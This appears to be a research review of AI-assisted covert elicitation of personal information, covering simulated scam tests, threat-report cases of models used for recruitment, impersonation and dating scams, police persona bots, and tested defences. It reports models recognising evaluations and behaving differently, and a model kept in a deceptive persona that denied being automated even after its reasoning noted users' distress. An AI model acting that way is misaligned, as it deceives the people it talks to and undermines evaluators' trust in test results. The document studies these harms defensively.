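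Simulated victims may also be too wary. Models are trained on a great deal of text about scams and may recognise one sooner than most people would. The victims in that simulation were also told not to give real sensitive information, which protected against leaks but may have made them more careful. In the Chinese conversations, Claude identified 69 percent of the scams when playing the victim, and Llama identified 16 percent. Both played an ordinary person, but the rates are too far apart for both to be close to what ordinary people would achieve.

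Making the target more realistic would help, for example by giving it a reason to talk, something to lose, and the option of leaving. But a detailed description can't guarantee realistic behaviour, so researchers would have to check the simulated targets against real people, as *InterviewPlayground* did for open interviews. Simulations might rank questioners correctly even when they misestimate how much people disclose. In that case, a developer could use them to decide which models to test on people.

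Models may also recognise that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found internal signs of this recognition in 43 percent of conversations, and evidence that it influenced the model's behaviour. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35 percent. The audit covers the model's behaviour in general, so the rate in elicitation tests could be higher or lower.

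The direction of the effect is also uncertain, and cheema criticises Anthropic for saying little about it. A model playing the questioner might hold back to look safe, or it might try harder because it can tell no real person will be harmed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions more generally that a lack of observed failures doesn't prove a model reliable in other settings.

Refusals can also hide a model's ability. Yuan and colleagues excluded OpenAI's GPT models because the models refused from the first turn to play the scammer. Those refusals don't show how skilled the models would be if someone removed their safety training or gave them a task that looked harmless. A low score that includes refusals could likewise come from a model that is bad at elicitation or from a skilled one that usually declines.

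Anthropic deals with this by running its influence test on versions with little or no safety training, and xAI reports its MakeMeSay scores before safeguards. Laboratories should also test a version with safeguards, because most attackers would have to use that version. The gap between the two scores would show how much the safeguards protect. For open-weight models, the score without safeguards matters more, since anyone who downloads the model can try to remove the safeguards through further training.

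## Recorded use by criminals, spies and police

Most public evidence on whether people use models to draw information out of others in the real world comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe accounts they have banned. The table lists five cases in which a model helped somebody approach or talk to people under a pretext. The consulting offers and the Indonesian scam come from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), and the rest come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026).

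| Case | What the model did | What people did | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting offers to US officials | Drafted emails | Chose the targets and the technique | None |
| Recruitment of sources in Syria | Profiled targets, wrote messages, translated replies | Ran the conversations | Not reported |
| Impersonation of an Iranian activist | Chatted with the activist's contacts | Set up the false identity and directed the work | Messages used to profile dozens of people |
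| Dating scam aimed at Indonesian men | Posed as a receptionist, then wrote and translated messages | Took over on Telegram and demanded money | Money, according to the scammers |
| Network of dating apps | Chatted as thousands of invented people | Made video calls and tapped suggested replies | Payments, and some disclosures of illness or distress |

Neither company gives a count of what the targets disclosed.

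### Consulting offers to American officials

OpenAI banned a small group of accounts that probably belonged to users in China. The users wrote their prompts in Chinese, mostly during mainland business hours, and had ChatGPT draft English emails from a supposed Hong Kong firm called Nimbus Hub Consulting. The emails invited state-level US officials and policy analysts to advise the firm's clients for pay.

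The users specified most of the technique themselves. They asked ChatGPT to flatter recipients by citing their government experience, to promise bonuses while staying vague about the work, and to move the conversation quickly to a video call. One user uploaded screenshots of an American's LinkedIn profile for ChatGPT to use in personalising the email. ChatGPT also answered general questions, such as where federal agencies have their offices, and explained how to install face-swapping software that one user wanted for live video.

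OpenAI found no evidence that anyone replied, and couldn't tell whether the users had sent the emails. It considers recruitment by a foreign intelligence service a possible aim, but says some of the requests looked like ordinary hiring. ChatGPT helped only with the invitation. Any elicitation would have come later, on the video call, where a paid adviser might have explained a policy without knowing which government was listening.

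### The same approach without AI

Spies were making such offers online before chatbots could write them. In 2020, Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean, pleaded guilty in Washington to acting as an illegal agent of Chinese intelligence, and a judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison. According to the facts he admitted, Yeo looked for targets on a professional networking site and set up a fake consulting company. Its job advertisements drew more than 400 CVs, about 90 percent from US military and government personnel with security clearances. Chinese intelligence officers had advised him to find out whether targets were unhappy at work, short of money or supporting children.

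Yeo then paid some of his contacts to write reports, supposedly for clients in Asia. A civilian working on the F-35B fighter, who had confided in Yeo about money problems, gave him information about what Japan's purchase of the aircraft would mean for the region. An army officer at the Pentagon wrote about how an American withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China. This was elicitation in the sense used here because the contacts knew what they were writing but not who would read it. No language model was involved, although the networking site's algorithm kept suggesting new contacts to Yeo.

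Yeo was one of many. In 2023 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, estimated that Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. In November 2025 MI5 warned members of Parliament about two recruiters' LinkedIn profiles that it connected to China's Ministry of State Security. These warnings concern false identities and don't establish that AI wrote any of the messages. *The Digital Case Officer*, a 2025 paper from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, says many such Chinese profiles probably now use AI-generated pictures and tailored messages, but it doesn't document a case.

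Yeo's results suggest that AI did not help the Nimbus Hub users much. He obtained CVs and reports he paid for without using a chatbot, whereas the Nimbus Hub users had one and are not known to have received a reply. The model may have helped them write fluent English, which Yeo could do unaided.

### Recruiting in a language the recruiter doesn't speak

Language mattered much more in a case involving Syria. Anthropic describes a user who worked in Chinese, knew no Arabic, and tried to recruit people who might have access to Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. The user offered to pay for reports on those units. Anthropic believes, with low confidence, that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security.

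The user first used other software to collect messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned the messages into profiles in Chinese, noting who was short of money, separated from family or disillusioned, and scored how approachable each candidate was. It then drafted messages in Syrian Arabic and translated the replies as they came in. The user also had it play an Arabic-speaking expert who checked the dialect, the military vocabulary and the psychology of each approach.

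Claude refused several requests, including one for help with covert interrogation and one to create many false personas, but it helped with most of the operation. Anthropic's account implies that at least some targets answered, but doesn't say whether anyone agreed to report or what they revealed.

This is better evidence of uplift than the Nimbus Hub emails because the user couldn't have held these conversations alone. A human interpreter could have done the same job, but the user would have had to find one who spoke the right dialect and trust them with a secret operation.

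People whom Anthropic links to the People's Mojahedin Organization, an exiled Iranian opposition group, had an AI agent copy a real activist's Telegram account. The agent read about 8,400 of the activist's posts to learn his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know an AI was involved. The same people also analysed about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

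Of the five cases, this one probably comes closest to elicitation by a machine, since the contacts trusted the person they thought they were talking to and the group used what the contacts wrote. But Anthropic classes it as an influence operation and doesn't say what questions the agent asked. It is also unclear how many of the 52,000 messages came from the agent's own conversations. Someone who takes over a trusted identity may learn a lot without asking anything unusual.

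Google's reports describe attackers using AI more to prepare for conversations than to conduct them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) warns of "rapport-building phishing", in which a model keeps up a believable conversation before the attacker sends anything harmful. It gives two examples, but doesn't report that Google's Gemini model conducted the conversations in either. The Iranian group APT42 gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario likely to get a response, and also used it for translation. A North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters used Gemini to research defence companies, technical jobs and salaries. Google had not seen state-backed attackers achieve any breakthrough with AI.

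By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing a move towards industrial-scale use of generative models. This trend covers attackers' work in general, including hacking, so it isn't evidence that elicitation in particular had grown. OpenAI's June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), covers two propaganda campaigns and no attempt to recruit sources or obtain secrets.

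### Dating scams and invented companions

The Indonesian scam, which OpenAI traced to Cambodia, began with social media advertisements for a fake dating agency, aimed at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. Anyone who clicked reached a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which asked what kind of woman and relationship they wanted and sent them to Telegram. There, human workers using ChatGPT and an automated system continued the conversation. Eventually a "mentor" pressed the target to complete a series of tasks, each requiring a larger payment than the last.

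The scammers used ChatGPT to help write daily reports that gave each victim's status and a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to take in a final payment. Such an estimate requires some idea of what a person can afford. OpenAI doesn't say whether the scammers got this from conversation, earlier payments or guesswork. Their messages suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at once and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this.

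Another Cambodian group in the February report posed as lawyers who could recover money for fraud victims, and built a website imitating the FBI's internet crime centre. Visitors who clicked to file a complaint reached a Telegram account. This is a clever way to collect information, because people reporting a fraud expect to explain who they are and what they lost. OpenAI records the fees the group demanded but not what victims told the group.

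OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a similar network in the Cambodian border city of Poipet. Its members used ChatGPT to invent dating profiles and investment experts, translate chats with victims, advertise jobs for human "chatters", and record workers' debts and fines. Some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts. Gressel and colleagues' informants had said that trafficked workers were cheaper than commercial models, and this network was still recruiting people to chat in 2026.

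The dating-app network relied far more on automation. A studio in China ran more than 20 apps that it advertised as fully human, but about three in four of the profiles were AI personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of no more than about 94 per user.

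Real people were there mainly to make the apps seem authentic. They made live video calls and followed users back on social media, and when they sent messages, a smaller model from another company offered them a choice of three replies. Claude was instructed never to admit to being automated and to take each conversation through fixed stages. Other software tracked which users had become suspicious.

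The studio made its money by charging users for messages, so it didn't need their personal information. Some users still told the personas about serious illness or acute distress. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, the model's private reasoning identified the harm, but its replies stayed in character. An operator who wanted personal information could have collected it from the same conversations, or added a few questions to get more.

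The case also shows a limit to checking system prompts. Anthropic says the personas' instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion service, and that no single exchange revealed the charges or the deception.

### What the companies can see

These cases are not a representative sample. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel activity rather than typical misuse, so the proportions in its report don't show how common each kind of misuse is. Each company also sees only how its own models are used. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that banned users increasingly seemed to combine several models, and none of these companies can see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers.

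One case in OpenAI's February report shows how much a company can miss. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a propaganda campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. OpenAI learned more only because the user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports. These suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT, and described hundreds of staff and the use of locally run Chinese models.

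Companies are also more likely to catch careless users. In the Indonesian case, someone who asked ChatGPT for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer". A competent intelligence officer wouldn't reveal their occupation and would have no reason to tell the model the purpose of a friendly conversation.

Even when a company finds an operation, its logs are incomplete. OpenAI could read the Nimbus Hub drafts but not the users' email accounts. It estimated the scammers' income from what they typed into ChatGPT, and workers may exaggerate their results to please a supervisor. A prosecution like Yeo's reveals more about what the targets handed over, but only after investigators have caught someone.

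These gaps probably make the number of cases look too small. AI may also look more important in each case than it was, because a provider sees the part of an operation that goes through its model and much less of the rest. OpenAI tries to correct for this by saying that targeted advertising seems to have been a key reason people responded to the Indonesian scam. Its 2025 report also found that banned users were mostly adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it. The dating-app network is an exception, since it could hardly have offered thousands of companions without a model to play them.

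### Undercover personas for police

Police forces have bought AI personas too. 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* (2025), an investigation based on public records, describes Overwatch, a product of the New York company Massive Blue. Overwatch offers police invented characters that talk to suspects by text message and on social media. Departments near the Mexican border were paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for the technology. Its intended targets included suspected drug and human traffickers, as well as "radicalized" activists and college protesters.

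Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots* explains that the system first scans social media and other open sources for possible suspects, then adopts a persona to approach them. The personas include a 14-year-old boy, a pimp and a student protester. According to Liberty Nation, a commentary site citing WIRED, Pinal County in Arizona signed a $360,000 contract for up to 50 personas. The state paid for it with a grant meant to prevent human trafficking.

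As of summer 2024, 404 Media knew of no arrests resulting from Overwatch, and no later results seem to have become public. The product could still be useful, because police may collect intelligence for years before arresting anyone. Nobody outside the company and its customers can tell whether suspects answered the personas, or whether what they said was true. The sales material describes what Massive Blue hoped to provide, so it is weaker evidence than the AI companies' logs.

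Police targeting of traffickers and protesters also raises different concerns. An officer who talks to a suspected trafficker is at least investigating a crime, while a persona that befriends student protesters may mostly collect information about lawful activity from people who aren't suspected of any crime. Software makes this kind of collection easier.

### The forecast of a digital case officer

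SCSP expects intelligence agencies to go much further. The think tank argues that AI could help case officers, who recruit and handle secret sources, at every stage of their work. A system could search for people with access to secrets, judge what might motivate them, and befriend them through an invented persona. According to the paper's summary, it could manage hundreds of these conversations at once, though the figure in other passages is "dozens".

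The paper opens with a story written by a language model and set in 2028. An AI system called MARA notices a foreign researcher who seems frustrated at work and has posted online questioning the ethics of national research policy. With an officer's permission, it starts a conversation with the researcher on a technical message board, pretending to be a fellow specialist. About a week later, the researcher suggests a secure way to stay in touch, and the officer takes over.

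SCSP based its forecast on published sources and workshops with intelligence officials, former practitioners, lawyers and people from the AI industry. It didn't test such a system. As evidence that criminals already do something similar, it cites a survey in which more than one in three respondents said they knew someone a chatbot had approached in an online scam. That figure depends on people recognising a chatbot, which participants in the romance-scam experiment seldom did.

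The number of conversations is the most plausible part of the forecast, because the dating-app network held far more in 2026. But its users had signed up to meet people, whereas government scientists are trained to distrust curious strangers. A system could hold hundreds of conversations with such scientists and learn nothing useful. In the Syrian case, a model profiled candidates and a person ran each approach, which is closer to SCSP's scenario, but the results are unknown.

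SCSP's paper also seems inconsistent about what AI can do. It says that algorithms cannot build the trust needed to persuade someone to betray their country, but also predicts that they will build rapport and trust over months of conversation. It addresses this with a plan in which AI would find people and start relationships, while human officers would handle the most important ones.

### Proposals for human control

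The paper's main safeguard is "meaningful human control", an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. It requires that a system respond to the moral concerns of the people who design and use it. It also requires that at least one person who understands the system, and their own responsibility for its effects, be answerable for what it does. SCSP would reserve four kinds of decision for people:

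- choosing an individual as a target
- formally recruiting that person
- giving a source a high-risk task
- taking any step with serious legal, diplomatic or moral risks

A named officer would be responsible for each operation, and a second officer would check it for signs of enemy counterintelligence. The system would log every message, with a short explanation for each one it sent. Inspectors could examine the logs, and Congress would receive regular reports. Agencies would treat anything the AI learned as information they had collected themselves, and would delete or mask records about Americans found to be of no intelligence interest.

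These rules fit recruitment better than elicitation. Once an officer has approved a target, the AI could talk to that person for months before anyone had to decide whether to recruit them. Officers might never have to make that decision about someone like Marta, who reveals useful facts without becoming a source. An agency could close this gap by requiring approval for the topics the AI may ask about, as well as for the target.

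Reading the logs would also take a lot of time. If one officer supervised 200 conversations with ten messages a day in each, reading all 2,000 messages at 15 seconds each would take more than eight hours. The officer would have to rely on samples or automatic alerts, and a slow change of subject might not trigger an alert. The model's explanations may not help much either, since its stated reason for a message isn't necessarily what produced it.

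SCSP worries that an AI might exploit a personal tragedy or pretend to be in love, and wants explicit limits on such tactics. But it also proposes having the system look for financial distress and professional grievances, much as the user in the Syrian case had Claude do. A human officer would have to decide when using such knowledge becomes coercion, which the four decisions don't settle.

### The case for human officers

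In *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), Thomas Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer, argues that AI will make human intelligence more valuable. He describes the article, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, as an argument about what agencies ought to do, and makes few claims about what they are doing now.

He gives three largely independent reasons. First, AI will make technical collection, such as analysing satellite images, cheap enough for every country, so the advantage will come from secrets only people can obtain. Second, AI will fill electronic channels with convincing fakes. If a government hid each sensitive phone call among ten fake ones, an informant inside might be the only way to tell which was real. Third, as people lose trust in electronic messages, meetings in person and hidden packages will become more useful for communicating with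 sources.

Mulligan's argument is about what human sources know and how officers can reach them securely, so it could hold even if machines became better conversationalists. He accepts that AI already rivals people at persuasion in some limited settings, and none of this shows that a person is better than a chatbot at getting someone to talk.

He also suggests several uses for AI. An officer could consult a model before a meeting about which topics to avoid and how to answer objections, or receive its suggestions through an earpiece. An "AI officer" could hold the first conversation with people who walk into an embassy offering secrets, many of whom are lying or disturbed. In an interview for Defense One's *AI may revive old-school tradecraft even as it transforms intelligence work*, Mulligan said that humans would remain essential to collecting intelligence from people for the foreseeable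 future.

The main practical difference is that SCSP would let the AI befriend the target over weeks or months, while Mulligan mainly wants it to advise the officer who does. Two of his points count against SCSP's plan. Sources can use language models to invent plausible intelligence, so an agency with hundreds of automated conversations might collect a lot of false information. And if people learn that a friendly stranger online may be a program designed to persuade them, they have good reason to trust all such strangers less, including those that intelligence agencies send.

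## Tests of defences

Marta could protect herself by distrusting every friendly stranger, but she would lose the company of the other dog owners. Researchers have tested more selective defences. Some rely on the user, some check messages on the user's device, and others act inside the model or monitor the channel that carries the conversation. Advice to targets has had mixed results. A list of protected facts helped the secretaries in the ViKing calls, but a briefing did little to help sources questioned by an interviewer using the Scharff technique.

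### Users who try to hide a fact

People can hold back a revealing remark only if they see what it reveals. Wang and Feamster tested whether people do see this, using 32 short comments from SynthPAI, a dataset of invented online posts. Each comment allowed a model to infer one of eight attributes, such as age, income or occupation. Each of the 240 participants read four comments and rated, on a five-point scale, how likely a model was to infer each attribute.

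On average, participants recognised 48 percent of the attributes that a model could infer. Random ratings would have scored 40 percent, because two of the five points on the scale counted as a yes. Random ratings that avoided the midpoint would have scored 50 percent, so whether participants did better than chance depends on how one defines chance. They did best on location (67 percent) and worst on occupation (21 percent).

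The researchers then told participants which attribute each comment revealed and asked them to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer that attribute. The researchers gave ChatGPT the same task and also tested Rescriber, a tool that finds personal details in a message and replaces them with placeholders or more general words.

| Who or what rewrote the comment | Inference blocked |
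|---|---|
| Participants | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 50% |
| Rescriber, using placeholders | 24% |
| Rescriber, using general words | 12% |

Rescriber found nothing to change in 22 percent of the comments, and its reported rates exclude them. Counting those comments as failures would lower the rates to about 19 and 9 percent. Its developers designed it to catch details that people state directly, so it is not surprising that it missed indirect clues.

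One comment came from an invented taxi driver who felt that people showed more respect when being driven. A participant reworded it but still mentioned rides, and the model inferred the occupation. ChatGPT removed all mention of driving, which prevented the inference. In a comment about a haunted palace in Munich, ChatGPT removed the palace's name but kept the description of an executed monarch wandering its ornate halls, and the model still identified the city. When a participant removed those details too, the model could not identify the city.

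Wang and Feamster sorted 124 of the participants' rewrites by strategy. Paraphrasing was the most common and worked 37 percent of the time. Deleting a detail worked 63 percent of the time, replacing it with something more general 67 percent, and making the statement ambiguous 71 percent. The researchers tried to include as many successful rewrites as failed ones, so these rates overstate how often rewrites ordinarily succeed, but the gap between paraphrasing and the other strategies is still informative.

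Marta would have a harder task than these participants because nobody would tell her which fact to hide. She might also make more effort, because the facts would be her own. But a stranger who got a vague answer could ask another question, and no one did that in this test.

### Detectors on the user's device

A program on a phone or in a browser could check each message before it is sent. Older detectors such as Microsoft's Presidio look for fixed patterns, like the format of a telephone number, and use a small model to pick out names. They work poorly on conversation. Zhan and colleagues' language-model extractor agreed closely with a human coder (a kappa of 0.82), but Presidio's kappa was only 0.32.

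Newer results support the same conclusion. *REDACT* (2026) tested such detectors in several languages and measured recall, the share of personal items that a detector finds. For highly sensitive items, recall was 7 percent for Presidio, 74 percent for GPT-4.1 and 77 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Presidio found only 2 percent of the items that people mentioned in part.

Sending a message to a company's large model for checking would expose any personal data in it to that company, so researchers have tried small models that run locally. In *A Comparative Study of Light-weight Language Models for PII Masking* (2025), a fine-tuned Mistral 7B reached an accuracy of 0.876 on real, untidy messages from the chat service Discord. According to the paper, models of this size may respond too slowly for live chat. In *RedactionBench* (2026), small language models fine-tuned for the task did worse than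 even smaller specialised models. OpenAI has released an open-weight detector, Privacy Filter, that can mask personal data without the text leaving the user's machine.

Better detection of names and numbers would not have helped Marta much, because she gave no surname, address or telephone number. "Half past three" is harmless in a message about a train but useful to a burglar in a message about an empty house. A detector that ignores context will miss the message about the house or, if it flags every time of day, constantly interrupt people over harmless ones. It may also mistake a mention of a rose for a person's name.

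*RedactionBench* assumes that information can be harmless in one setting and private in another. A blood pressure reading belongs in a conversation with a clinic but not in one with a travel agent. Sensitivity is also hard to rate. In *REDACT*, two sets of sensitivity labels agreed 90.5 percent of the time, but kappa was only 0.25. These figures imply that about 87 percent agreement was expected by chance, probably because most items fell into the same level. A detector that judges one item at a time will also miss cases where several individually harmless answers together identify someone.

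### Training a model to refuse

Developers can also train models to refuse to collect personal information covertly. Models already refuse some such requests, but researchers have got past these refusals in the London trial and in phishing experiments.

Open-weight models limit this defence further. Nobody supervises a downloaded copy, and an attacker can try to train the refusals out of it. The developer cannot recall the copies or force anyone to install a safer version.

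Heiding and colleagues observe that a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intent, so stricter refusals by closed models would also block honest uses. A prompt that tells a chatbot to ask about someone's health and finances poses the same problem, because it could come from a fraudster or a hospital.

Training the model to refuse to lie, rather than to refuse to ask the questions, could reduce that problem, since honest interviewers don't need to lie. In the Beijing trial, giving a misleading reason was the most successful of the four strategies when used alone, so blocking it could help. But a model often can't tell whether the reason in its system prompt is true, and it can move gradually from harmless topics to sensitive ones without saying anything false.

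No one seems to have published a test of a model trained specifically to refuse covert elicitation. A useful test would also count how often the model refused to conduct legitimate medical, support and research interviews, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

### Models that screen email

Heiding and colleagues tested language models on both writing and detecting phishing emails. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o rated how suspicious 381 emails were, and the researchers counted a rating of at least 50 percent as a detection.

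| Emails | Number | Flagged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 18 | 0% | 11% |
| AI-written, sent to participants | 51 | 100% | 15% |
| AI-written, for invented targets | 250 | 100% | 2–50%, depending on the writer |
| From public phishing databases | 53 | 81% | 69% |
| Written by human experts | 9 | 100% | 55% |

Claude caught 97.25 percent of the phishing emails overall, while GPT-4o caught about a quarter. Claude caught all 51 of the AI-written emails, which is impressive because more than half of the people who received them clicked on them. It caught every email that other models wrote, so it was not just recognising its own style.

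The results would be more certain if the 381 emails were more varied. The same tool produced 301 of them, so a detector that recognised patterns in the tool's writing would do very well. Claude also often cited the sender's address as a reason for suspicion, and that clue would be missing if an attacker wrote from a colleague's hijacked account.

Eighteen legitimate emails are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flags 15 percent of legitimate emails would have about a one in 20 chance of flagging none of those 18. In an earlier, smaller test, asking models directly whether an email was suspicious improved detection but led Mistral Large to raise many false alarms. Both models in the main test are old, and newer ones may do better.

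Screening is cheap, at $3 to $9 per 1,000 emails by the researchers' estimate. It can catch an email that uses information an attacker has already gathered, but it does nothing to stop the attacker from gathering that information in an earlier conversation.

### Guards for a whole conversation

*Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) studied detectors for that earlier stage. The researchers had language models simulate 1,350 professional chats in which a supposed recruiter, journalist or funding agency contacted someone. In 900 of the chats, the questioner secretly sought personal data, financial details or intellectual property. In the other 450, the questioner had the same role but no hidden goal.

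The best ordinary model classified 67 percent of the chats correctly when given one example of each kind. The researchers' own system, SE-OmniGuard, reached 81 percent. It uses small models to examine the questioner's tactics, the information exchanged and the target's personality, and a larger model to make the final decision.

Failed attacks were easier to spot because the questioner kept repeating obvious requests. Chats in which the questioner had won the target's trust but not yet obtained the information were harder to spot. These detectors are therefore weakest against patient elicitation, where an early warning would be most useful. The 81 percent figure also depends on the system already knowing the target's personality, and it comes entirely from tests on simulated people.

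Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, tested whether a model could protect someone during a conversation. They gave each of five models 300 invented conversations about renting a home, 240 of which were scams. At up to five points in each conversation, the model could let it continue, advise the renter to verify something, give a warning or stop it. The researchers counted anything except continuing as an intervention.

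| Guard | Intervened in scams | Intervened in legitimate chats | Intervened in scams and named the right problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 1.7% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 20.0% | 34.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50.0% | 1.7% | 44.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.2% | 31.7% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Claude's result shows that a guard can catch nearly all of these scams while interrupting few honest landlords. Whenever Claude intervened in a scam, it did so before the scammer asked for documents or money. Llama interrupted legitimate chats more often than fraudulent ones. It also intervened more often in scams that sounded suspicious (32.5 percent) than in those with neutral wording (17.5 percent).

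In 60 of the scam cases, the contact was a real person who had no control over the flat on offer. Claude intervened in 51 of them but identified the problem in only 16. A renter warned about the wrong problem might check only the contact's identity, confirm it, and then pay.

The scammers could not adapt when the guard intervened, because their messages were fixed in advance. Each scam also led to a clear request for documents and a fee. Marta's stranger never makes such a request, so a guard trained to detect one might not flag the conversation.

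### Bots that question scammers

Elicitation can also protect people when the target is a scammer. *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) analysed five months of emails from a system that posed as potential victims. ChatGPT wrote the replies, and a person reviewed each one before sending it. The aim was to find mule accounts and report them to banks. Scammers use these bank accounts to collect and move stolen money.

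The system wrote to 2,638 addresses known for sending scams. Scammers replied from 1,285 of them, and 466 conversations, or 17.7 percent of all attempts, produced account details. The paper reports a success rate of 31.7 percent among conversations that got a reply, although 466 out of 1,285 is 36 percent. Elsewhere it reports 509 successes in 1,599 conversations, which is 31.8 percent. The typical disclosure came after eight messages and a little over three days.

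For 34 of the days, operators could edit the replies, and they sent 69 percent unchanged. Editing made almost no difference to the overall success rate. Disclosures came sooner in that period, but a 34-day window leaves out the slowest ones, which took months.

These are real secrets from real criminals, which is unusual in research on elicitation. But a scammer has to reveal them to get paid. A bot that gets them by offering money and asking where to send it is therefore weak evidence that a model could elicit secrets from a guarded official.

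Scammers who build relationships first are slower to disclose payment details. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes CHATTERBOX, a system that ran social media accounts for 37 invented people and waited for scammers to approach them. In seven weeks, it conversed with 568 scammer accounts. Scammers gave cryptocurrency addresses in 2.9 percent of conversations and accounts on the payment service Cash App in 3.7 percent, typically after 70 or more messages. The language model cost about $2 a day at its busiest, so long conversations with few results may still be worthwhile.

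In the transcripts, scammers also elicit information themselves. One asked about an invented man's age, job and daily routine, then claimed to go to bed at nearly the same time.

*The Imitation Game* used a similar approach to investigate how scams operate. Its system, LURE, engaged 53 sellers of illicit services across 98 Telegram groups and collected information on their pricing and how they avoid detection.

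### The price for honest users

Base rates matter for warnings, as they do for matching accounts to names, because most conversations are honest. Suppose one rental chat in 100 is a scam, and the guards perform as they did in Xu and colleagues' tests. In 10,000 chats, Claude would catch about 96 of the 100 scams and interrupt about 165 honest conversations, so a little over a third of its warnings would be right. GPT-4o would catch 55 scams and interrupt 1,980 honest conversations. Fewer than 3 percent of its warnings would be right, and people would soon learn to ignore them.

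The harm also depends on what each interruption involves. A renter advised to check a landlord's identity has to make a phone call, which is a small burden compared with losing a deposit. A wrongly blocked email may cause someone to miss a job offer, unless they can find it in a spam folder.

Privacy warnings interrupt people who have good reason to share information. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) describes a panel that halts a message containing a name, address, telephone number or date of birth and offers to anonymise it. Someone reporting a missing parcel would see the panel when they gave the delivery address. Masking can also remove necessary details. A patient who hides their age may get the wrong advice about a medicine, and a research interview stripped of personal detail may be worthless. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026), a comparison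 of masking tools for company documents, therefore measures how many ordinary business terms survive as well as how much personal data leaks.

Refusals are more disruptive than warnings because a user can choose to dismiss a warning. If a model will not ask about drinking or debt, clinics and advice services can't use it to take a history, even if they explain the purpose openly.

Bots that question scammers burden ordinary users the least, since they talk only to suspected criminals. Their main risk is mistaking an honest person for a scammer. Spokoyny and colleagues reduced this risk by never making the first contact, having a person approve the first ten exchanges, and ending any conversation that didn't clearly look like a scam. These precautions take staff time, which the $2-a-day figure doesn't include.

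Even a guard that makes no mistakes also reduces privacy, because it has to read private conversations. To protect Marta from one stranger, it would need access to everything she writes in the dog group. SE-OmniGuard would also need a profile of her personality, which would be useful to an attacker.

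## Company policies and laws

The defences described so far rely on Marta or on software that reads her messages. Company policies and laws instead make whoever builds or runs the chatbot responsible. Most of these rules deal with fraud, false identity or manipulation, and it is often unclear whether they cover friendly questions asked for a hidden purpose.

A hypothetical case can test these policies and laws. A company offers a free wellbeing chatbot that openly says it is an AI and gives sensible advice about sleep and stress. Its system prompt also instructs it to find out where users work and when they are usually out, and the company sells the answers without telling anyone. When a user named Marta mentions that she is tired, the chatbot asks what time she gets up and what her job involves.

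### What the AI companies forbid

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a usage policy for customers who build on their models. The companies can close an account for breaking the policy without proving that anyone committed a crime or suffered harm.

| Company | Rules closest to the wellbeing chatbot | Why they might not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No soliciting private information without permission | The examples include health data and unlisted contact details, but not employers or routines |
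| OpenAI | No profiling of people's private or sensitive information without their authorization; no deceit | It is unclear whether an employer's name counts as private |
| Google | No use of personal data without legally required consent; no deceptive actions | The consent rule depends on local law |

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans social engineering as a way into computer systems and as a type of fraud, but the wellbeing chatbot isn't breaking into anything or taking Marta's money. The policy also bans building profiles of people for sale without their knowledge, though only when the data is combined from several sources to support another prohibited use. This chatbot gets all its data from Marta.

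The remaining rule is the general ban on soliciting private information without permission. The better reading is that Marta agreed to tell a wellbeing service about her day so that it could advise her, and didn't agree to a sale, though the company could argue that she gave permission by answering. The same reading applies to the word "authorization" in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is less clear, though its ban on deceptive actions might cover the chatbot.

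All three companies could therefore justify closing the account. But none of their policies requires a chatbot to explain why it asks a question. Anthropic requires consumer chatbots to disclose that they are AI, which this one already does. Anthropic also requires a qualified person to review individual medical advice, but exempts general wellness content, such as content about sleep and stress. A chatbot that kept to such content could operate without anyone reading its conversations.

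Chatbots in OpenAI's store must follow the same policy, because OpenAI adopted a single set of rules for all its products in October 2025. The November 2026 version requires prior approval for services that give other people direct access to OpenAI's models. An app that uses a model only for its own features, such as the wellbeing chatbot, doesn't need approval.

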